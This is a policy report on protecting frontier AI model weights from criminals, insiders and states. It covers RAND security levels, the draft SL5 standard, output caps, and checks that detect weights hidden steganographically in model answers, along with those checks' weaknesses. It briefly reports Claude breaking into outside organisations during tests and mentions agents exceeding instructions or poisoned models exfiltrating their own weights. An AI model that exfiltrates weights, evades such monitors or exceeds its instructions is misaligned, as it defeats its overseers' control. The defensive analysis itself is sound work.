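This example uses invented numbers to illustrate when SL3 would be enough. Suppose criminals or insiders have a 5% chance of stealing the weights in a year, and such a theft has a 20% chance of putting them in the hands of a group that wants a weapon. The risk from these thefts is then 1% a year. Suppose states have a 20% chance of stealing the weights, but only a 2% chance of then passing them on, selling them or losing them to such a group. This adds 0.4%. If SL3 cuts the first risk by 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. That is a large improvement,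 but four fifths of the remaining risk comes from states.

If states instead lose control of stolen models 10% of the time, they account for 2 percentage points of the danger, and SL3 reduces the total only from 3% to 2.1%. So the case for going beyond SL3 depends heavily on how carefully states guard the models they steal, about which very little is known. It also depends on whether an open-weight equivalent has appeared by the time a state loses its copy.

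It still makes sense to start with SL3, because it blocks the most direct route to people who would use a weapon and because SL4 includes everything in it. A project whose model gives serious help with biological weapons should go beyond SL3.

### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

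If the report is right, both companies may be able to stop most crime syndicates and insiders, but not the ordinary work of a major intelligence agency. That agrees with Anthropic's view that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to its model's biological abilities. The rating "just below SL3" is imprecise, because RAND's experts disagreed about whether the SL3 list should be slightly stricter or slightly looser. Two competent assessors could easily place the same company on different sides of the SL3 threshold.

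The companies have improved their security since RAND published its framework. In 2024, RAND listed several urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, and found that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted them. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, OpenAI began tightening its security in the summer of 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI isolated much of its technology from the internet and sharply reduced the number of people who could see new algorithms.

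In late July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into outside organisations during security tests, in some cases as early as April. It found out only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to check. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that many security specialists would see this as "sloppy" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). A company that took about three months to notice what its own model was doing on the internet might also be slow to notice a careful intruder. However, companies don't keep their most valuable weights in test environments, and Anthropic may watch those weights much more closely.

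AI agents now make RAND's scale harder to apply, because they can do some of the work that it measures in people and months. Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) reports that American officials and security specialists think AI is strengthening both low-level criminals and intelligence agencies. Protection that would have stopped an OC3 attacker in 2024 may therefore no longer be enough. An agent that works inside a company with access to its code and passwords is also a possible insider threat, whether an intruder manipulates it or it exceeds its instructions on its own.

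### The record of thefts and leaks

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models at the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

The two statements are compatible because, in the cases RAND meant, the developers had chosen to share their weights with outsiders, so nobody had to break in. A recipient, or someone close to one, then passed the weights on. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and in March 2023 somebody put them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

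These leaks are mainly evidence about weights on customers' premises, where the developer can't supervise the staff and one person is enough to leak a model. They provide little evidence about whether a spy could copy weights from a developer's own servers. They also support the claim that nobody can undo a theft, since neither company could get its model back.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. If spies had stolen weights from three companies by the end of 2025, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public by then, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them would be 0.9³, or 73%. A theft by criminals would be harder to hide, particularly if they demanded a ransom or tried to sell the model. The record is therefore more reassuring about OC3 than about states.

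### Whether a company can withstand a state

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It thought the products and practices then available could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the missing technology might take five years to develop, or until 2029 if work had begun at once. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national-security community.

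Some of its experts were more pessimistic and claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An attacker with 1,000 skilled people and several years needs to find only one route among dozens, while the defender has to watch all of them. Defense is even harder when the model is in daily use, because its answers have to leave the building, engineers have to repair the machines, and the company keeps changing the software.

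History gives this view some support. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone and had strong reason to protect it, but China still stole many of the plans. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI companies, because the F-35 programme had to share its plans with contractors in several countries. A developer can store its weights in a few buildings, although it has to keep using them.

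At the other extreme, some experts thought the measures on the SL3 list were enough to stop any attacker. Such wide disagreement among well-informed people suggests that nobody has good data on what the strongest attackers would do to a well-protected AI company. Such data is unlikely to become available, because the attackers keep their successes secret and a test team can only guess at methods that are years ahead of public knowledge.

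RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* partly answers the pessimists by describing a purpose-built facility in which a trained model could answer questions at SL5, with strict limits on what can pass in and out. The facility is a design rather than a working data centre, and the model would have restricted connections and software that rarely changes. That might suit a government department or a laboratory that works with dangerous biology, but it would not suit a consumer product that browses the web and gets new features every week. Whether an owner can protect a model in daily use from attacks by a state may therefore depend on which uses the owner is willing to give up.

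Security can also be worthwhile without being impenetrable. If a company reaches SL4, a state can no longer rely on the kind of operation it runs more than 100 times a year. It has to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it could otherwise direct at a rival's war plans or nuclear forces. That might deter the state from targeting most models, but perhaps not the best model in the world, which a government could well value more than the war plans.

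Delay also helps, but only if the company finds and removes intruders, so that the next attempt has to start again. An OC5 operation takes years, and by then an open-weight model may match the one the spies set out to steal. But a spy who gets inside after two years will take the newest model instead.

Stronger protection of the weights might push a state towards easier methods, such as distillation or hiring away staff. The company may lose nearly as much commercially as if the weights were stolen, but the shift still reduces weapons risks, because neither method gives a terrorist group as much direct help as the weights would.

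### Whether a government would guard the model better

If only a state can resist another state, one option is to put the most dangerous models in government custody. A government can run security checks that a company can't, it has networks with no outside connection, and its intelligence services may learn of a planned attack in advance. RAND's SL5 already includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most secret information.

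But governments get hacked too. On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were probably behind several recent break-ins at American agencies. Officials were "quite confident" that such hackers had entered a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Intruders had also compromised the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

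Nobody has established how far the break-ins went, and the access may have been shallow, according to El Español's *EEUU investiga si hackers vinculados a China piratearon* (2026). Officials and experts were struck by how many targets the hackers reached at the same time, which suggested that they had used AI. China denied the accusations. President Trump had played down such incidents in November, saying that each country spies on the other. If a government regards espionage as routine, the threat of punishment probably won't do much to protect an AI company from spies.

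These break-ins are poor evidence about how well a government would guard model weights. The CIA system was unclassified, and a government would presumably keep a dangerous model on a classified network. The loss of the NSA's hacking tools is more relevant, because those were among the agency's most closely guarded secrets. Custody by a capable government may well be safer than SL3, but it doesn't guarantee protection from the attackers who matter most.

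Much of the security benefit of transferring the model to a government would come from isolating it, not from government ownership. A company could get much of the same protection by disconnecting its model from the internet and giving access to only a few vetted people. A ministry would lose that protection if it connected the model to hundreds of offices. A transfer would also give attackers two targets unless the company gave up its own copy, which it could not do while still selling access to the model.

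## Technical and physical measures

Isolation provides most of a model's protection against a state, but it makes ordinary work harder. A project would therefore normally begin with measures that let it keep its products and internet connection, and start early on measures that take years to put in place.

### What a company can do within a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security requirements for protecting model weights against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a company could introduce the requirements in stages within six to twelve months.

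RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for computer systems in general. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says American government contractors already have to apply that catalogue, so the short timetable is believable for a company with such contracts, though it is still an estimate. Checking whether the 262 controls leave gaps between them takes longer than installing them.

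ETSI, a European standards body, published similar requirements for AI data centres in 2026. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes the main ones. These requirements are a good guide to what an attainable security programme includes, though ETSI did not write them for a particular class of attacker.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
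|---|---|---|
| Each account can reach only what its owner's work requires, and nobody can log in remotely with full control of a machine | A thief using one stolen password to reach the weights | The few accounts that do need the weights |
| Encryption of models and data, with keys tied to particular hardware | Use of a copied file on the thief's own computers | Theft while a machine has the weights decrypted |
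| Secure boot, in which a machine checks at start-up that nobody has altered its system software | Malicious software that loads before the machine's defences | Flaws in the genuine software |
| Separation between users who share AI chips | One customer of a data centre reading another's model | An insider who controls the whole machine |
| Protected logs | An intruder erasing the traces of a break-in | Intrusions that nobody looks for |
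| A verifiable record of how each model was developed and trained | Confusion about which models to withdraw after sabotage | Poisoned data that looked normal when it arrived |

RAND's controls against model theft also include encryption and restricting access by job role, which work best together. If the decryption key never leaves a chip in the developer's building, a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot run the model. The thief then has to reach a machine that is using the weights, and the access rules limit the number of these machines and of the accounts that can reach them.

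None of these measures stops an attacker who can take over one of those machines or plant an employee among the few people with access. Defending against such attackers is much more disruptive.

### A draft standard for the highest level

The most detailed public plan for SL5 is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft in March 2026. The June edition has 43 controls and is still version 0.1.

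The draft contains few controls because it covers only requirements that a project must plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

The draft is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so they accept a design that cannot serve the public. That design is much harder to accept for a company that still depends on its customers.

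### A network with no outside connection

Under the draft, staff develop, train and use the protected models on a network that has no link to the internet or to any other outside system. An attacker can't send it a malicious email or scan it for flaws from abroad, and malicious software that gets in has no ordinary way to send information back to the attacker.

The network can include several sites, with encrypted lines between them. At both ends of each line, the data passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that if one has a flaw or a back door, the data is still protected. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this encryption can withstand a state over long distances. A spy could also record the traffic and wait for somebody to break the encryption.

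Attackers can still get into an isolated network through an employee, an infected disk or equipment altered before delivery. The draft therefore puts the model weights behind another barrier in case attackers breach the outer network.

### Weight enclaves and signed code

A weight enclave is an isolated part of the network within one building. Computers may work with the unencrypted weights only inside an enclave. Training, running and retraining the model all take place there, as does research on its internal workings. A company can have enclaves in several buildings but may not connect them directly.

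Machines inside an enclave run only programs that the company has specifically approved. Staff test and review each program, then attach a digital signature, a number calculated from the program and a secret key. The machine checks the signature before running the program, and the check fails if even one character has changed. An intruder therefore can't run their own software, and a disgruntled engineer can't run a script that copies the weights to a disk. The draft also bans engineers from programming interactively in the enclave, which means typing a command and immediately seeing the result.

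Researchers need more freedom than the enclave allows, so the draft lets them experiment in the wider network. An AI model in the enclave can propose an experiment and write its code, but the code runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges. Most experimental code can run without full human review because it has no access to the weights.

Signing fails if a reviewer misses a flaw, if an attacker steals the secret key, or if an approved program does something its reviewers did not expect. An attacker who exploits any of these failures may be able to read the weights, but still has to get them out of the building.

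### A limit on outgoing data

The draft requires hardware that caps how much data can leave an enclave each second. The cap applies equally to all traffic, so it does not depend on detecting a theft. A large model's weights take up far more space than its answers, so the cap can let answers out while making the weights slow to copy.

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit, since it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. As an illustration, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each contains 8 trillion bits.

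| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights | Time if the thief compresses them to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

At about four bytes per token, one megabit a second still carries roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about 600 simultaneous sessions with the model at 50 tokens a second each. A research department could do much of its work within that limit. A public service with a million simultaneous sessions would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in 83 minutes.

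A company can do more work under a low limit on outgoing data if it sends less for each task. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending only the plan for an experiment to a weaker model outside, which would carry it out.

The times in the table assume that the thief can use the entire capacity. If legitimate work takes up 90% of it and the thief avoids disturbing that work, a theft that would have taken 93 days takes about two and a half years. But theft is faster if several enclaves hold copies of the same model. With ten enclaves, each limited to one megabit a second, a thief could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in just over nine days. A company should therefore set one limit for all copies combined.

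How much a theft must be slowed depends on how soon the model loses its value to the thief. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months on most measures, so a theft that takes 23 days would finish before they caught up, while one that takes 2.5 years would usually yield something anyone could download by then.

The cap does little to protect small models. At one megabit a second, copying out a specialised model with a billion weights would take just over two hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a company needs other controls when the weights are not much larger than the outputs. The cap also does little to prevent distillation. In the 93 days it takes to copy the trillion weights, the same connection could carry 250 billion tokens of answers, far more than a competitor needs to retrain a model of its own. The company therefore has to give those answers only to people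 it trusts.

The cap limits only data sent out over cables. Someone can avoid it by walking out with a disk, so it works only if guards, locked doors and searches prevent that.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

A company that serves the public can't use such a low limit, because it has to send answers to millions of people. An attacker who controls one of its servers can hide pieces of the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through an ordinary customer account.

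When the model could equally well write "big" or "large", the attacker's software can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Each answer reads normally, but over millions of answers these bits add up to a copy of the model's weights. A filter that looks for long strings of numbers won't detect this, and a filter that looks for improbable sentences won't either if the attacker uses only words that fit.

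Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the fact that a language model's choice of words is not truly random. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. Given the same model, question and seed, the software should pick the same tokens every time.

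A second server, which the attacker does not control, can check each answer. It uses the same seed to work out which tokens an honest server would have picked, and it flags answers that differ too much. Some differences are normal, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes which token is picked. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only within that small natural variation.

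Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data an attacker could still steal without being detected by the check, using open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. With the 30-billion-weight model, an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the capacity, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, a thief would need about a day to take a one-terabyte model without the check and more than 200 days with it.

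The benefit depends heavily on how much text the company sends out. For the hypothetical service with a million sessions, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from 83 minutes to about 12 days. That gives security staff time to notice it, but a much smaller margin than 200 days would. If an enclave limited to one megabit a second used the same check, the theft would take about 50 years instead of 93 days, provided the thief had no other way to get the data out.

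Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. The model writes one token at a time, but the checking server can process a finished answer all at once, which Rinberg and colleagues say is typically three to ten times as fast. Mathematical proofs that an answer came from the right model would provide more certainty, but current methods take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for fairly small models.

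The check's false alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their abstract and as 0.01% in their list of results. For every 100 million honest items checked, the first figure could mean nearly a million false alarms, while the second would mean 10,000.

The check also assumes that the second server has not been compromised, so an attacker who controls both servers can defeat it. It cannot detect a model writing out its own weights as its normal answer, because the second server would reproduce the same text. It also does not cover backups, disks or electronic leakage. The paper presents the check mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, and tests it on models far smaller than the frontier models it would have to protect.

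### Shielding against electronic leakage

Computers give off faint radio signals as they work, and their power use changes with what they are calculating. A spy with good equipment can sometimes reconstruct data from either from outside the building. Governments call the defences against this TEMPEST.

Thiergart and colleagues require protected rooms with metal shielding and their own power conditioning, so that a spy can't read anything useful from the power line. They ban all wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and permit windows only where safety rules demand them. Computers that handle the weights must also go in shielded cabinets that reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies.

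Shielding protects the weights mainly by protecting their encryption keys. A spy who could read one bit a second would take about 250,000 years to copy a trillion weights. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and the same spy could read it in just over four minutes. A thief who obtained a key would still need the encrypted file, so losing the key alone would not expose the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how strong the cabinets' shielding must be, or whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own room. The answers greatly affect the cost. Under their draft, the company's own security chief certifies the building, and they ask whether that gives as much assurance as a government inspection.

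### Encryption inside the chip

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the main processor can read what the AI chips are doing. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted except inside the chip that processes it. The chip can also prove which code it is running, a process called attestation. The owner of the weights can require this proof before sending them, and refuse if the chip is running unapproved code.

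In a paper on running AI models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two uses for the technique: hiding a customer's data from the company that runs the model, and hiding the model from whoever runs the computers. The second use is the important one for weapons risks. With it, a developer could rent computers from a cloud provider without having to trust every technician there.

The chips on sale don't yet offer this protection against a state. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory separate and to verify their code, so an attacker who breaks the protected part of that processor can access the weights. Manufacturers also design commercial chips on the assumption that nobody will attack them physically, so they don't promise protection against a technician with a probe or a state that intercepts a shipment. Nvidia's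 newer generation, Rubin, may have different gaps.

Another weakness is what the draft calls a composition attack. Suppose the company has approved a small program that moves data within a chip and another that sends out finished results. Each is harmless by itself, but an attacker who controls the server may be able to use the first to move the weights into the place reserved for results and then use the second to send them out, even though both programs have valid signatures.

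One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences of programs, as in Ascend-CC, a design researchers demonstrated in 2024. The other is to combine many small programs into a few large ones and check that none of them can leak data. A company could do this without waiting for the chip makers, but its engineers would have to build and check a new combination whenever they changed how the model runs.

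The draft also asks for chips that encrypt the data passing between them and detect tampering. The chips may erase their secrets when they detect it. If all these measures fail, the attacker can read the weights, and only the guards and the limit on outgoing data remain.

Leaders and specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. An industry survey reported by VentureBeat found that, among organisations more generally, 18% used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it. Wider demand should give chip makers a reason to improve the technology, but most of those buyers need protection from criminals and curious cloud staff rather than from a foreign state with access to the chip factory.

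### Screening what comes in

An isolated project still needs training data, software and new equipment, and an attacker can hide something in any of them. Thiergart and colleagues recommend holding all outside data in a separate staging area, where automated detectors would search it for material that might plant a hidden trigger in a model or manipulate an AI that reads it. People would review at least a sample of what the detectors flag, and only data that passes could enter the project.

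The authors admit that today's detectors are not good enough against skilled attackers and that they don't know whether better ones will be developed. They require companies to fund research and to record which detector version examined which data, so that staff can repeat the search if a better detector becomes available.

Human review can't make up for weak detectors in very large datasets. Suppose a company collects a billion documents and its detectors flag one in a thousand. Reading the million flagged documents at two minutes each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work, and that person still wouldn't see the poisoned documents that the detectors missed.

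Under the draft, companies would test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. Staff would check, for example, that the main processor can't read a chip's memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. They would also examine critical parts with methods such as X-ray. A back door built into a chip at the factory could bypass every protection on it. Testing a sample may miss a back door that affects only a few chips.

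When screening fails, the other measures limit theft much better than sabotage. If a poisoned model tries to send out its own weights, the limit on outgoing data still restricts how much it can send. But no limit on quantity will stop a poisoned model from giving a false answer on one particular subject, because that takes only a few words.

### What the measures cost

The most immediate drawback is slower development. An engineer who could once fix a fault in the training software within minutes has to write the change, wait for tests and review, and get it signed. Frontier companies improve their models by trying many ideas quickly, so these delays affect the core of their work. The draft reduces the delays by allowing unrestricted experiments outside the enclave, but experiments that need the best model's weights still have to go through the full process. Nobody has measured how much slower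 a company would become.

Training across several sites may become impossible at one megabit a second. Each site trains on part of the data and then sends the others its corrections to the weights. A full set of corrections can be about as large as the weights, so a single exchange would take about three months, and ordinary training needs exchanges far more often.

The draft permits larger transfers on encrypted disks. A van that carries a terabyte for an hour averages about two gigabits a second, thousands of times faster than the limited cable. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might need only one exchange a day, or 90 exchanges in a 90-day run. If that were not enough, a company would have to train each protected model at one site and find enough land and electricity there. The disks also create a new target, since each one holds something close to a copy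 of the model.

The hardest drawback to avoid is that a company can't serve customers from the protected network, because the draft allows nothing there that the public can reach. The company could put a second copy of the model on ordinary servers, but a thief would then steal that copy, and the protected network would secure only the versions not yet on sale. To benefit fully, the company has to keep its most dangerous model on the protected network and sell a weaker one. That is reasonable for a model that can help design a pathogen, but the company gives up the income from its best product.

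RAND's design for a highly secure data centre partly avoids this problem for a small number of users. It relies on data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction, and on critical parts whose correctness engineers have proved mathematically. RAND thinks a project could build such a site today with proven technology, and recommends it for national security and emergency services.

SL3 costs a modest amount, since much of the work is rearranging and monitoring systems that a company already has. SL5 is enormously expensive because it requires new buildings and probably new chips. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects full-scale SL5 data centres for AI to cost tens of billions of dollars.

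### Why buildings and chips need years of notice

Security features in chips take years to develop, according to the draft, whereas a company can change a password rule in an afternoon and rearrange a network in months. A manufacturer has to settle these features before it sends the final design to the factory, so a buyer who asks for better memory protection when the chips are already on sale has to wait for a later generation.

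A protected room needs continuous shielding in its walls, floor and ceiling, with special treatment wherever a pipe or cable passes through. Builders can include this in a new data centre fairly easily, but to add it to a finished one full of running computers, they might have to take much of the building apart.

The SL5 Task Force wants frontier companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants a company that has prepared to be able to switch to full protection within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months.

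On the present course, according to the same page, SL5 will probably not be ready by the time AI can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues, whose own target begins in 2028, note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by that year. Anthropic treats several models on sale in 2026 as able to help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, so part of the need for security already exists. A company that starts working toward SL5 today would have to rely for at least two years on SL3 measures and any others it can add, such as limits on outgoing data and output checks.

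### A proposed national programme

Nevo argues that companies will not build SL5 protection on their own. A back door that a foreign state plants for use in wartime doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. He proposes a two- to three-year American government effort, led from the White House, that would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations.

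Some of this work is research that would benefit every developer. The defence research agency DARPA would work on tools that rewrite insecure software and prove the result correct. Other agencies would help chip makers adopt protections against tampering, including some that the government has so far not shared. Officials would also trace where AI hardware and software come from and might stockpile critical parts. Every three months, specialists from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with methods that commercial testers can't copy. These exercises could provide some of the missing evidence about what the strongest attackers can do, though the results would probably stay secret.

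The buildings are the most expensive part. The government would first study whether existing sites could be converted, then pay for small pilots that run models but don't train them, and finally own full-scale sites that companies help to operate. IFP compares this arrangement to the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Nevo presents the programme as a way to create options and says that it would not in itself slow AI development. The research would not, since it commits nobody to anything, but a full-scale site might, because it would compete with ordinary data centres for chips, electricity and engineers. Yudkowsky's objection to military custody would also apply to a government-owned site. The research and the pilots avoid most of these problems and would show whether the designs work before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars.

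The American government has made a much smaller start. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, examines the threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security sites. Companies could comment on the draft until 25 September. Private firms would not have to follow the final version unless a contract required it.

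Developers could also use Nevo's pilot sites in an emergency, moving a model there if they discovered only after training that it was dangerous.

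## Staff, secrecy and the division of knowledge

A shielded building and a limit on outgoing data give little protection against staff who work inside with the model weights. A staff member becomes an insider threat by using legitimate access to steal, leak or sabotage, whether willingly or under pressure. Projects guard against this with four practices that are easy to confuse.

Vetting means checking whether a person is trustworthy enough to have access. American government agencies vet current staff as well as applicants, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), since someone who was reliable when hired may not stay reliable. Need-to-know limits even trusted people to the information their work requires. Compartments make that limit formal. The project sorts its secrets into groups, keeps a list of who may see each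 group, and controls what passes between them. Research closure, the withholding of results from publication, limits what outsiders learn but not what staff can see.

A project can vet its staff, keep its work secret or limit what each employee knows without doing the other two. For example, a university laboratory might vet everyone but publish everything, while a start-up might publish nothing but let every employee read all its code.

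### Fuchs and Hall

The Manhattan Project kept almost all of its research secret from outsiders. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, also divided the work among several sites and limited most people to the information they needed for their jobs. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the scientific staff to discuss the whole problem together because he thought they would solve it faster.

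Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, and Theodore Hall, an American who joined at 18, both worked at Los Alamos. Each gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the plutonium bomb. Neither knew that the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

Historians usually agree with Bostrom that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, and David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. The true figure is uncertain because the Soviet project was also short of uranium, and stolen bomb designs could not help it mine uranium faster.

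Better vetting might have stopped Fuchs. British security officers had reports of his communist connections but cleared him, and the Americans relied on the British clearance. Hall was so young that vetting had little to examine. Dividing information more strictly within Los Alamos would have limited what Hall learned, but would have done less against Fuchs, who worked on the theory of the design. It might also have delayed the bomb. Searching people at the gate would not have been enough, because both men understood the information they were passing on and could leave with it in their heads.

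### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

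A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory evidence in 2011. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's charge, but that the science alone could not establish their origin. The FBI also had other evidence, including records of Ivins working alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before the mailings.

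If the FBI named the right man, a rule that nobody works alone with dangerous material would probably have stopped him, unless he had found an accomplice. Better vetting might have stopped him earlier. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists examined his medical records and judged that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known about it. Compartments would not have helped, because he needed anthrax for his vaccine work. A stocktake would not have helped either, because bacteria multiply, so the stock can look complete after someone removes a small sample.

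### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, the Google employee who turned confidential files into PDFs, was an engineer hired in 2019. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, he took more than 1,000 files. Prosecutors also spoke of more than 2,000 pages, as SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports. The documents covered AI chips and the software that runs them in large data centres, not model weights, so they would have helped somebody build the infrastructure for training models.

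According to the indictment, Ding copied most of the files over about a year from May 2022, while he was dealing with Chinese technology companies. A colleague later scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China. Google discovered the earlier copying only at the end of 2023.

Vetting in 2019 could not have uncovered business ties he formed in 2022. A need-to-know rule would have limited the theft to the files his job required, which for an infrastructure engineer might still be a lot. The most useful measures would have been software that blocked uploads of work files to personal accounts, and an alert when one person moved hundreds of files.

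Model weights are more like Ivins's spores or Ding's files than Fuchs's knowledge of the bomb design. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so an insider has to copy the weights or carry them out, and a second person or a monitoring system might notice. Algorithmic insights can leave in somebody's head, as the bomb design did, so to protect them a project has to rely much more on choosing the right people and limiting what each of them learns.

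### Staff rules in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to the protected models and critical security systems. Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the closest a private company can come to government clearances. Every employee fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances.

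| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary company access) and 2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; level 1 staff screened again every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring than at levels 1 and 2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with people who know them | Two-person approval for critical operations; giving notice of travel |
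| 5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; screened again every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Level 5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a level 5 escort the whole time. Two authorised people must always be present.

Any operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian. A company can enforce this by splitting an encryption key so that neither person's part works alone. The rule makes a large difference if disloyalty is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people have access and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, but the chance that at least two are willing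 is only 1.7%.

Having fewer custodians also helps. With five instead of 20, the chance that any of them would be willing to steal falls to 4.9%, and the chance that two would be falls to 0.1%. These figures assume that custodians turn disloyal independently. But a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one would look for a second, and two friends might share a grievance. Companies can make collusion harder by regularly changing who works with whom.

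Ding's case shows why the draft also requires continuous monitoring. His main copying lasted about a year, so even a thorough check every 13 months could have missed all of it. Monitoring can cover conduct as well as computer activity, because some insiders quarrel with colleagues or show growing resentment before they act. Thiergart and colleagues want security staff, lawyers and the personnel department to work together on such cases and suspend a person's access when the signs are serious. But many people who argue with their managers are simply unhappy at work, and staff who know the company treats complaints as warning signs may stop complaining.

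In RAND's study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest some older methods, including compulsory holidays, since a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been concealing, and planting false information so that a leak can be traced to its source. At the stricter levels, each compartment has its own encryption, so a planted employee with legitimate access to one cannot read the others, and an administrator with wide privileges on the computer system cannot simply open them all.

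Restrictions on staff are hardest to enforce after people leave. A company can take back badges and devices, cancel accounts and remind people of their confidentiality agreements, but former staff keep what they know. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, which generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a departing researcher can usually start work at a rival the following week. It would be difficult to prove later that the rival's new method came from the researcher's memory of confidential work and not from their general skill.

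### Why companies cannot vet as governments do

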